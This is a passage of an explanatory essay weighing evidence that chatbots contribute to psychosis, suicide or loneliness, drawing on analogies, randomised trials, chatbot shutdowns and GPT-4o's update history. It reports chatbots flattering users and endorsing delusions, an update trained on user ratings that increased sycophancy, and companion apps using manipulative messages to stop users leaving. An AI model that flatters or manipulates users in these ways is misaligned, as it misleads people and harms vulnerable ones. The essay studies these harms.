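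Separation from a chatbot is also hard to study in practice. *You're Not Crazy* describes the woman who tried to reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. In hospital, her doctors withheld her stimulant, reduced her antidepressant, tried several antipsychotics and gave her a drug to help her sleep. Her delusions resolved, and she went home after a week. Even if she did not use ChatGPT during her stay, nobody can tell which change helped.

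### Cannabis

Cannabis is a closer comparison, as a common exposure that might contribute to psychosis in a minority of users. Swedish researchers who followed some 50,000 military conscripts from around 1970 found that those who had used cannabis heavily were more likely to develop schizophrenia later. Other studies have found higher risks with frequent use and strong cannabis. In laboratory experiments, THC, the main intoxicating ingredient in cannabis, has briefly produced psychotic symptoms in healthy volunteers. Researchers still disagree about how much of the long-term association is causal, because people prone to psychosis may be more inclined to use cannabis.

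Chatbot research has no equivalent of the conscript study or the THC experiments that linked cannabis to psychosis. Hill argued that once one harm is established, slighter evidence can be accepted for another if it is similar. The evidence on chatbots is slighter than the evidence on cannabis but not similar to it, so his argument gives it little support. The comparison shows that an exposure can be harmless to most users and still contribute to psychosis in a few. Cannabis could also confound studies of chatbots, since some people may smoke it while talking to a chatbot late at night.

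### Suicide contagion

The effects of media coverage are good evidence that words can affect suicide. Suicides tend to rise in the weeks after heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide, in some studies by about a tenth. In Vienna, suicides on the underground fell sharply after newspapers began to report them less sensationally in 1987. Stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis may even be protective. A chatbot's words to a suicidal user therefore probably make a difference too.

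But suicide contagion is thought to work mainly by imitation, with the reader identifying with someone who has died, whereas chatbots are criticized for agreeing with users or failing to send them to other people for help. The effects of news stories are also easier to study. Millions of people see a story on the same day, so researchers can compare suicides before and after it. Chatbot conversations are private and start on different days, so any deaths they contributed to would be scattered through the year.

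### Social media

Social media resembles chatbots in its rapid spread, its young users and the commercial reward for keeping them engaged. The debate over its harms also shows the risk of relying on population trends. *Girls’ suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds* (Williams, 2026) reports that the suicide rate among American girls aged 10 to 14 more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2024. Smartphones and social media spread during the same period, and some researchers regard the timing as evidence of harm. Yet other measures of teenagers' mental health have improved since 2021, even though nearly all teenagers were still using social media.

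Better-designed studies have not settled whether social media harms mental health, and the dispute has also reached the courts. Large surveys usually find only a weak association between teenagers' time online and their wellbeing. Students' mental health worsened at American colleges as Facebook became available there in the 2000s, which is stronger evidence of harm because the students did not choose when it arrived. Trials that asked adults to give up social media for a few weeks have had mixed results, with some finding small improvements.

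None of these results applies directly to chatbots. Social media is usually thought to harm people through other people, by exposing them to bullying or to comparison with better-looking peers. A chatbot has no audience and seldom makes its user feel inferior, although it may also take time away from friends. Years of asking teenagers how long they spent on their phones did little to establish cause, and surveys of chatbot use could have the same problem.

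### Technologies blamed in error

People who doubt the claims about chatbots cite other analogies. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and a later examination of his papers found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence. In the 1980s American campaigners blamed the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for suicides among its players. They collected cases, but the game had millions of young players, many of whom would have died by suicide even if it had no effect. Many chatbot users would likewise develop psychosis even if they had never used a chatbot.

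Radio and television are the most obvious comparison for psychosis. Torous told Harvard that nobody would reasonably blame them for psychosis, even though patients often believe that a set is talking to them, but he thinks chatbots are different. He can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because it is a one-way medium, but a chatbot does reply and may agree with the patient. The history of false alarms is also a biased sample, because it includes only technologies that turned out to be safe. A list of tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol would suggest that alarm is always justified.

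Analogy is the weakest of Hill's considerations because people can choose which analogy to use. *Pediatric acute kidney injury and adverse health outcomes* notes that, with a little creativity, one can find an analogy for every situation. A critic of chatbots can compare them to cannabis and a defender can compare them to comic books, but neither comparison adds any data about chatbots.

Analogy is more useful for deciding what to study and which precautions to take while the evidence is weak. By analogy with *folie à deux*, researchers could record whether the user or the chatbot introduced a belief, then study what happens when they are separated. Based on research on media coverage of suicide, chatbots could avoid romantic descriptions of death and include accounts of people who recovered when they talk about suicide. This change would place little burden on companies and users, so by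 Hill's reasoning about when to act, fairly slight evidence would be enough to justify it.

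## Evidence from trials and from withdrawn chatbots

Hill used "experiment" mainly to mean removing a suspected cause and seeing whether fewer people fall ill. He thought this could give the strongest support for a causal claim. The exposed people usually do not choose the change, so their habits and early symptoms cannot easily explain the result. For example, when the nickel refinery changed its process in 1923, the change affected every man who started work there afterwards.

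A randomised trial assigns the exposure at random, so without the exposure the groups would, on average, have the same risk. The trial by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to Hill's idea, and in it a two-week break from AI slightly reduced loneliness. Most other trials give people a chatbot or vary how it behaves.

### Three weeks with a companion

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof and took part on an average of 6.6 days a week.

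The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health scale covering friendships, support and belonging. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not at the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. It could also mean that participants felt worse, since one of the three questions was whether they wanted or needed support right now.

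The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. With *n* people in each group, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

*detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations*

The analysis included 78 people who used Replika and 77 who played word games, so the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about 0.45 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.10, the size that Zhao and colleagues found, it would have needed about 1,570 people in each group. The result is evidence against a large average effect on loneliness, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

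People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, usually for the better. However, nobody randomised how humanlike it seemed, and this perception was not associated with scores on the social health scale. The 31 participants with signs of psychological vulnerability, such as low self-esteem and loneliness, did not report greater effects than the others.

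Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 14 of 65 people (22%) said they had continued with Replika, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) for the word games. This is some evidence that using a companion for ten minutes a day is not habit-forming for most people. But these participants used Replika because a researcher paid them to, and someone who seeks out a companion may find it harder to give up.

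### What the chatbot replaces

The effect of a chatbot depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Talking to one may help a lonely student who would otherwise be alone with nothing to do, but a student may be worse off if it replaces talking to a classmate.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester at university. Some chatted daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did. Among students who texted another student, loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

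Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it.

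These results seem to conflict with *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, whose experiments found that a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that the students in Li's trial had briefly met their human partners face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both criticisms are fair, though De Freitas also worked on the study with the more favourable result. Both findings could also be right, since a chatbot could make someone feel less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later. De Freitas notes that in the earlier study, the relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next.

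Li's trial supports the narrow claim that a chatbot may harm people if it takes the place of human company. It does not show that Sam made anyone lonelier, and UBC's researchers caution against reading it that way. It also cannot show how often chatbots replace human company, because the researchers decided who talked to whom. First-year students have plenty of potential friends nearby, whereas an isolated elderly person's realistic alternative to a chatbot may be closer to writing in a journal than to talking with a classmate.

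### Sycophancy and certainty

The trials described so far compare a chatbot with something else. To find out what sycophancy does, researchers have to compare a sycophantic chatbot with one that disagrees. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned them to a chatbot that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved of it. The researchers set the sycophantic version to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

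People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends (0.22 to 0.75). They also trusted the chatbot more and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated inclination to reuse the chatbot after a single conversation, which is much weaker than the emotional dependence that people attribute to companion chatbots.

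In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The sycophantic reply made them feel more in the right by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply influenced their judgement just as much. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them from flattery.

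These experiments partly fill the gap in the evidence on mechanisms, because they measure how a chatbot's replies affect real people's certainty. But the effect was smaller for participants' own conflicts than for imaginary ones, as one would expect if people are harder to persuade about their own lives.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the 1.03-point difference could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. In an earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts partly to leave room for people to change their minds and partly to avoid distressing them. That version covers two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people, so it doesn't independently confirm the results.

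### Chatbots built for therapy

A chatbot can also reduce symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either received a chatbot called Therabot or went on a waiting list. According to Psychiatric News (2025), Therabot's developers trained it on simulated therapy sessions written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist.

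Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among participants with depression. This figure compares the same people before and after treatment, so it overstates Therabot's effect. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad and would have improved somewhat anyway. The effect is how much more they improved than people on the waiting list, and even that difference may partly reflect disappointment at having to wait.

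Other trials suggest a more modest benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants in total. The chatbots delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. They reduced depressive symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average person with a chatbot ended up with milder symptoms than about 66% of people without one. The effect on anxiety, from eight studies, was close to zero (0.03 standard deviations, interval −0.09 to 0.15).

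These trials count against the idea that talking to a chatbot is harmful in itself. They also make harm from other chatbots somewhat more plausible, because if a chatbot's words can relieve depression, badly chosen words might deepen it. They do not show that ChatGPT or Replika is safe, because they tested different chatbots.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
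| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Li | 296 | 14 days | Supportive chatbot, fellow student or journal | Loneliness fell only with the fellow student |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 | One conversation | Sycophantic or disapproving chatbot | Flattered users felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
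| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | Four weeks | Therabot or waiting list | Symptoms of depression improved more with Therabot |

### Why trials cannot settle the question of psychosis

None of these trials tested whether chatbots cause psychosis, and it is hard to imagine one that could. Researchers usually exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania from such trials to protect them from harm, but these are the people most likely to show an effect.

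A trial in the general population would have to be enormous. Let p₀ be the yearly risk without the chatbot and p₁ the risk with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial needs:

*people per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²*

At the pooled rate that Jongsma and colleagues found, about 27 people in 100,000 have a first episode each year. If chatbots doubled that risk, p₀ would be 0.00027 and p₁ would be 0.00054:

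*7.85 × 0.00081 ÷ 0.00027² ≈ 87,000*

Researchers would therefore have to follow about 174,000 people in total for a year, and would expect only about 24 first episodes in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a 10% increase in risk would require about 6.1 million people per group. For suicide, at the US rate of about 14 per 100,000, detecting a doubled risk would require about 168,000 people per group.

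Even these figures assume that everyone does as the researchers ask for a whole year. Suppose a third of the people assigned to avoid chatbots use them anyway, and a third of those assigned to use them lose interest. The yearly risks would then be 36 and 45 per 100,000 instead of 27 and 54. The difference would be a third as large, so the trial would need about nine times as many people, or 785,000 in each group.

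A trial that recruited people at high risk would need a manageable number of participants. If 10% of patients at a specialist clinic would develop psychosis within a year without a chatbot, and 20% would with one, about 200 people per group would be enough. It would be hard to justify giving these patients chatbots, the suspected cause, but researchers could take those who already use chatbots heavily and help a random half cut down. Such a trial would not show whether chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people.

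### Companies that withdraw a chatbot

Trials cannot answer every question, so researchers also look for cases where people lost a chatbot without choosing to. Comparing people who chose to quit with those who continued would be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 439 Character.AI users a second time, 108 had stopped using it. Each standard deviation of heavier use at the start was associated with nearly twice the odds of continuing, so those who stopped had been lighter users on average. Some products also make leaving harder. De Freitas describes an audit in which all five companion platforms used emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to leave, such as telling them that the companion existed only for them.

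This is much less of a problem when a company changes or withdraws a product, because that affects people who would have carried on using it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, users lost a whole service or a particular character or model. Seven reduced how much people could chat or how much of their history they could keep, and five restricted what they could talk about. The other seven changed the underlying model, removed a feature or ended one way of using the service, such as an iPhone app.

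In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, though users could still talk to their companions. In August 2025, OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, and many users protested that they had lost a friend. Character.AI came under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. In October 2025, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime.

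De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts before and after the first two of these changes. Posts became more negative after both, but the Replika change produced more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. They did not expect losing it to disappoint them noticeably more than losing other things, which suggests their feelings were closer to grief than to a customer's annoyance.

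### An interrupted time series

Do and colleagues analysed 19 of the 30 disruptions, using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums about the affected products. They covered the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after. Software labelled whether each post expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness, and they calculated the daily share of posts with each label. For grief, they used a list of words from bereavement forums to score how positive and how emotionally intense the language was.

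They then fitted an interrupted time-series model, which estimates what would have happened if the earlier trend had continued. In simplified form:

*expected level = baseline + trend × day + control forums + jump + change in trend × days since the disruption*

The last two terms apply only after the disruption. The jump is the immediate change, and the change in trend shows whether the effect then grows or fades.

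The trend term keeps a rise that had already begun from being counted as an effect of the disruption. Suppose the share of anxious posts rises steadily from 10.0% to 10.5% in the 50 days before a disruption and averages 10.6% in the two weeks after it. The earlier trend alone would have taken the share to about 10.6%, so the jump is zero. Comparing only the averages before and after, 10.25% and 10.6%, would wrongly suggest that the disruption made people more anxious.

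The control forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. If an alarming news story upset people everywhere, distress should also rise in these forums, and the model can adjust for it. The model is also hierarchical, which means it estimates the effects of all 19 disruptions together. An estimate based on few posts moves towards the average for similar disruptions, so a few unusual posts have less influence.

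| Expression in posts | Immediate change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | Odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | Odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Emotional intensity of grief-related language | Up 0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.58 |

These estimates are for a typical disruption, and the increases are modest. If 2% of posts normally expressed suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The last two intervals include zero, so those two increases are less certain. Do and colleagues still report them because their rule limits how many of the reported effects are likely to have the wrong direction, and does not require each interval to exclude zero. The model showed no clear average increase in depression or loneliness, and the rise in stress faded by about 0.4% a day.

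The odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more (interval about 10% to 91%) after disruptions that removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or intimate conversation, than after other disruptions. This supports the idea that people were reacting to the loss of a relationship and not just to an inconvenient update. However, the language of grief also became more positive after these disruptions, perhaps because users wrote fondly about what they had lost. With only 19 disruptions and four risk factors in the model, adding more cases could change any of these comparisons considerably.

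### How well posts measure illness

People can express anxiety in a post without having an anxiety disorder, and the software can also mislabel posts. It was around 90% accurate in earlier tests, but when true cases are rare, false alarms can still outnumber them, as they could in OpenAI's count. If 1% of posts really express suicidal thoughts, and the software correctly labels 90% of those posts and 90% of the others, 11 out of 12 of its "suicidal" labels will be wrong.

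If these errors stayed the same before and after a chatbot disappeared, they would mostly hide an effect, but they may change. The software relies on words and short phrases, and when a service called Soulmate closed, many of its users described the loss as a death. If people write after a shutdown that a company killed someone they loved and that they cannot go on without her, the software may count more posts as suicidal even if nobody is thinking of suicide. Angry complaints could similarly make grief-related language look more intense.

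The analysis also counts posts rather than people. If a forum has 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them from anxious members, and a shutdown leads those members to post twice as often, their share of posts will rise from 10% to 18% (200 of 1,100) without anyone becoming more anxious. Users who were glad to be rid of a companion may leave the forum, and the analysis would then miss their posts.

The choice of disruptions could also exaggerate the effect. Do and colleagues included a change only if users had completely lost access or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. They did this to leave out trivial updates, but it also excluded changes that users accepted or welcomed. The average effect therefore partly reflects how the disruptions were chosen.

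Some of the 30 disruptions did not remove a suspected cause. One was the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. If sycophancy is harmful, that update added the suspected cause, so distress after it would mean the opposite of distress after a shutdown.

### Grief, withdrawal or the loss of a benefit

Hill expected illness to become less common once its cause was removed. Signs of distress became more common after companies removed or restricted chatbots, but even a perfect measurement of that distress would not settle whether the chatbots had helped or harmed users. Losing something harmful can also cause distress. Smokers are often irritable and miserable in the weeks after they quit, and people grieve for partners who treated them badly.

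| What the chatbot had been doing | First two weeks after removal | Six months later, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Harming users who depended on it | Worse | Better |
| Harming users who were not attached to it | Better | Better |
| Helping users | Worse | Worse, unless they find a substitute |
| Neither, but users were attached to it | Worse | About the same |

Three of these four possibilities predict distress in the first two weeks, the only period after a disruption that Do and colleagues studied. Their results are therefore good evidence that some users were attached to their chatbots, but cannot show whether using a chatbot had harmed or helped those users. The fading of stress doesn't distinguish the possibilities either, because withdrawal and grief both tend to ease with time. A longer study would have to follow individual users and record whether they moved to another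 product, because someone who replaces one companion with another within a week has not really stopped. Many Soulmate users recreated their companions elsewhere.

Character.AI's age limit offered a way to do this. Researchers could have surveyed 17- and 18-year-old users before the limit took effect and again six months later. Suppose loneliness fell by 3 points among the 17-year-olds, who lost access, and by 1 point among the 18-year-olds, who kept it. Because the two groups are close in age, most of the 2-point difference would probably be due to losing the chatbot, if few users had lied about their age.

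In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people became slightly less lonely without AI, which points in the opposite direction from the Reddit study. The two results are compatible, because losing a chatbot could be mildly good for most people and very painful for a few. Participants in the trial were ordinary ChatGPT users who had agreed to stop and knew they could start again after two weeks. The people who posted about Replika had often lost something they regarded as a partner, with no choice and no promise of getting it back.

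How a company withdraws a chatbot probably matters too. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced people's feelings of loss, especially among those who were strongly attached. In their own data, loneliness rose more when a company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations or keep using the old model for a while. Half of the 30 disruptions happened for safety or regulatory reasons. A company that withdraws a chatbot because it may be dangerous should still give notice and offer such help, because a sudden loss can hurt people even if they are better off without the chatbot in the long run.

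## Exposures that change with each update and each user

Some of the disruptions that Do and colleagues listed changed what a chatbot wrote without changing its name. That is a problem for all nine of Hill's considerations, because they assume that the exposure is the same over time and across users. Cigarettes changed slowly, so a relative risk from one year was a good guide to the next. ChatGPT behaved differently in the last week of April 2025 than in the first week of May, and it can respond differently to two people on the same day.

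### Multiple versions of treatment

In the counterfactual notation from the first section, Y(1) is a person's outcome with a chatbot. If the person uses one, the outcome a researcher observes should equal Y(1). Statisticians call this the consistency condition, which is unrelated to Hill's consistency between studies. The condition requires Y(1) to have a single value. If ten chatbots would affect someone in ten ways, "the outcome with a chatbot" has no definite meaning, and a study may be comparing "different treatments under the same label", in the words of *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*.

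In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) criticized studies that link obesity with early death for not specifying how people's weight would change. Losing ten kilos by exercising may affect lifespan differently from losing them by dieting. Judea Pearl replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018) that this criticism seems to make the notion of "obesity-related medical costs" undefined. The dispute matters less for chatbots because a company can switch one version off and another on, so the effect of each version is well defined.

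VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome if they receive version *k* of treatment *a*. In their example, the treatment is surgery and the versions are three surgeons. For chatbots, Y(1, A) would be a person's outcome with version A and Y(1, B) their outcome with version B. If the two are equal for everyone, researchers can ignore versions. They may be equal for one outcome and differ for another. For example, two versions could keep a user awake equally late, but if only one agrees that the neighbours are spying, they could affect the user's belief in the spying differently.

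Suppose 30% of heavy use is of version A, which doubles the risk of psychosis, and 70% is of version B, which leaves it unchanged. If both groups of users would otherwise have had the same risk, a study that does not record versions will find:

*pooled relative risk = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3*

The relative risk of 1.3 is an average of 2 for people on version A and 1 for people on version B, so it describes no individual user. If the company withdraws A, the average falls to 1 at once, and if it moves everyone to A, the average rises to 2. Another study, done when 60% of use was of version A, would find 1.6, and one done when the share was 10% would find 1.1. A reviewer could easily conclude that the three studies contradict one another, although all are correct and neither version has changed.

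VanderWeele and Hernán do not dismiss the pooled figure. It estimates the effect of chatbot use when people get whatever version they ordinarily would, which is useful to a parent who can't choose the version. But the estimate holds only for "the current policies for assigning versions".

A pooled relative risk may also hold only for current users. Suppose half the adults in a town have employers who pay for version B, which is harmless, while the other half can get only version A, which is free and doubles the risk. In the first group 80% use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20% in the second. Four-fifths of heavy users are therefore on version B, and the pooled relative risk for heavy users is 1.2. If everyone in the town became a heavy user, half would be on version A, and the relative risk would be 1.5. To get the second figure, researchers have to adjust for whether an employer pays,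 even if that affects mental health only through the chatbot.

Using a cut-off to define an exposure also groups different versions of it together. In VanderWeele and Hernán's example of 229 older adults in Chicago, people with a loneliness score above 35 later scored 2.44 points higher than the rest for depressive symptoms on a 60-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). Even without confounding, this difference estimates the result of a trial nobody could run, in which each person receives a random amount of loneliness from above or below the cut-off. The exposure in Perlis and colleagues' survey, "uses AI daily", similarly combines different products, versions and purposes.

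### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

The name GPT-4o covered several versions of the model that people most often blame for AI-associated delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year.

| Date | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | All |
| Late March 2025 | Update known inside OpenAI as GG | All |
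| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT begins to draw on all of a user's past conversations | Paying users in most countries |
| 24–25 April 2025 | More sycophantic update, known as HH | All |
| 27–29 April 2025 | New instructions to the model, then a return to GG | All |
| 3 June 2025 | Lighter form of the new memory | Free users |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | All, though paying users soon get GPT-4o back |
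| 3 October 2025 | Update to GPT-5's replies to people in distress | All on the default model |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The 0.1% of users who still chose it each day |

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward for the kinds of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an A/B test before the release, which gave some users the new version and others the old one, users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

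Training on users' ratings breaks a second assumption of most causal research. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes it as the assumption that the effect on one person does not depend on other people's exposure. A user who rates a flattering reply highly helps train the model that someone else will talk to next month. If feedback from both groups in a trial trained the same model, the two groups would gradually become more alike.

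The New York Times journalists Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* and found that the sycophancy lasted longer than the four days OpenAI's account could suggest. The rollback restored an earlier version, GG, which was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. In March, before the April update, OpenAI's leaders had also begun to receive puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

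The April update is therefore a poor explanation for most of the reported cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users at the time. At Jongsma and colleagues' pooled rate, about 1,460 of them would have had a first episode of psychosis in any four days. Doubling the risk for the four days of the update would have added about 1,460 cases worldwide, too few for any single hospital to notice. Most of the reported delusions also took weeks or months to develop. The March version and the new memory lasted long enough to matter, but they arrived within about two weeks of each other, so dates alone cannot separate their effects.

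OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". This admission concerns the model's replies and doesn't show whether more people became ill while it was in use. The dates of the cases might help to answer that question.

### Do the cases cluster around GPT-4o?

Bergson and colleagues searched Vanderbilt's records and found 28 cases of "AI psychosis", 24 of which date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The months after the release make up 57% of the period their search covered, so about 16 cases would be expected then if every month were equally likely. Chance would produce 24 or more about once in 800 times.

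But the months were not equally likely, because many more people used ChatGPT in 2026 than in 2023. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*), then 300 million in December 2024 and 400 million in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, put the number at 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for early August (quoted in Willison, 2025). By early 2026 it was around 900 million (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*).

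If use grew in a straight line between these figures, we can divide the 28 cases among the periods in proportion to their user-months, counting one user-month for each weekly user in each month.

| Period | Share of the time | Share of user-months | Cases expected | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4o (December 2022 to May 2024) | 43% | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 to August 2025) | 36% | 39% | 11 | 24 in these two periods together |
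| GPT-5 and later models (August 2025 to April 2026) | 21% | 51% | 14 | |

Growth in use alone predicts about 25 cases after GPT-4o's release, and Bergson and colleagues found 24, so growth in use accounts for the apparent cluster. Americans may have taken up ChatGPT earlier than the rest of the world, but doubling the early user-months would only lower the expected number to about 23. Clinicians also became more likely to ask about chatbots over time, which would increase the later count regardless of the model's effects.

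This does not rule out harm from GPT-4o. The period "after its release" includes eight months when GPT-5 or a later model was the default, which account for about half of all use. If most of the 24 cases fell before August 2025, they would exceed the 11 expected and be evidence against GPT-4o, but not if the cases were spread in proportion to use. Bergson and colleagues could check this with the dates they already have, though 28 cases are few and the notes named ChatGPT in only 15. A patient's notes may also date from months after the relevant conversations.

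The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed seem to point more clearly to GPT-4o. Only 86 gave a month and year for the start of the harm, and most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. If the harms had risen only in line with use, about a third would have started in those months, by the same estimate of user-months. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged its sycophantic update and introduced the new memory in April, but say the pattern may merely reflect increasing use.

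A simpler explanation is the way the accounts were collected. The Human Line Project's form was open from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026, and the median length of symptoms in the accounts was four months. If everyone had filled in the form exactly four months after their symptoms began, every starting date would fall between 7 April and 2 October 2025, almost exactly the two quarters in question, even with no change in risk. In reality people waited different lengths of time, which would make the peak less sharp but leave it in about the same place.

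Press coverage would have strengthened the pattern. By August 2025, Landymore wrote in Futurism of "mounting reports" of AI psychosis. A person who fell ill that summer could read about similar cases and find a support group within weeks, whereas someone who had recovered from an episode in 2023 may never have connected it with a chatbot. Clinic records would avoid both problems if staff had asked every patient about chatbots in the same way throughout.

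### When the user helps to write the exposure

Even if OpenAI had never updated GPT-4o, its users would have had different exposures, because a chatbot's reply depends on the user's message. If a version endorses 30% of delusional messages, a person who sends 10 in a month receives three endorsements, while a person who sends 60 because they were more deluded to begin with receives 18. A researcher who compared endorsements with symptoms would find a steep dose-response gradient even if the replies had no effect.

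The exposure in this example includes the outcome. Memory makes the problem worse, because a delusion expressed in March can influence a reply in June. OpenAI says memory sometimes increases the effects of sycophancy, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. A user's history may also make replies more cautious. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time.

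Illness can change which model a person talks to. By October 2025, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and the company moves 1,500 of them to a safer model. That model reduces their risk of hospital admission from 15% to 10%, while users not in crisis have a risk of 0.1%.

| Model | Users | Admissions | Rate |
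|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 1,500 in crisis | 150 | 10% |
| Ordinary | 500 in crisis and 98,000 others | 75 + 98 = 173 | 0.18% |

The safer model prevents 75 admissions, yet its users have 57 times the admission rate of everyone else. Drug researchers call this confounding by indication, because the patients who receive the strongest medicine are usually the sickest. Users also choose versions themselves, as ChatGPT now lets them pick a personality, such as friendly or candid, and adjust its warmth. If people with a friendly chatbot are lonelier, they may have been lonelier before they chose it.

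General questions about cause can be answered even if every conversation is unique. VanderWeele and Hernán distinguish a regime, which fixes the exact version of a treatment that a person receives, from a policy, which fixes the treatment and lets some rule, possibly unknown, determine the version. Researchers can't assign a conversation, but they can assign a model and compare everyone given it with everyone given another, whatever each person typed. The replies are then part of how the model has its effect.

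The same reasoning suggests that researchers could measure dose better if they sent every chatbot version the same set of delusional messages and recorded how often it endorsed them. Unlike a count of the endorsements each user received, this rate would not be affected by how ill a particular user is.

### Updates as experiments

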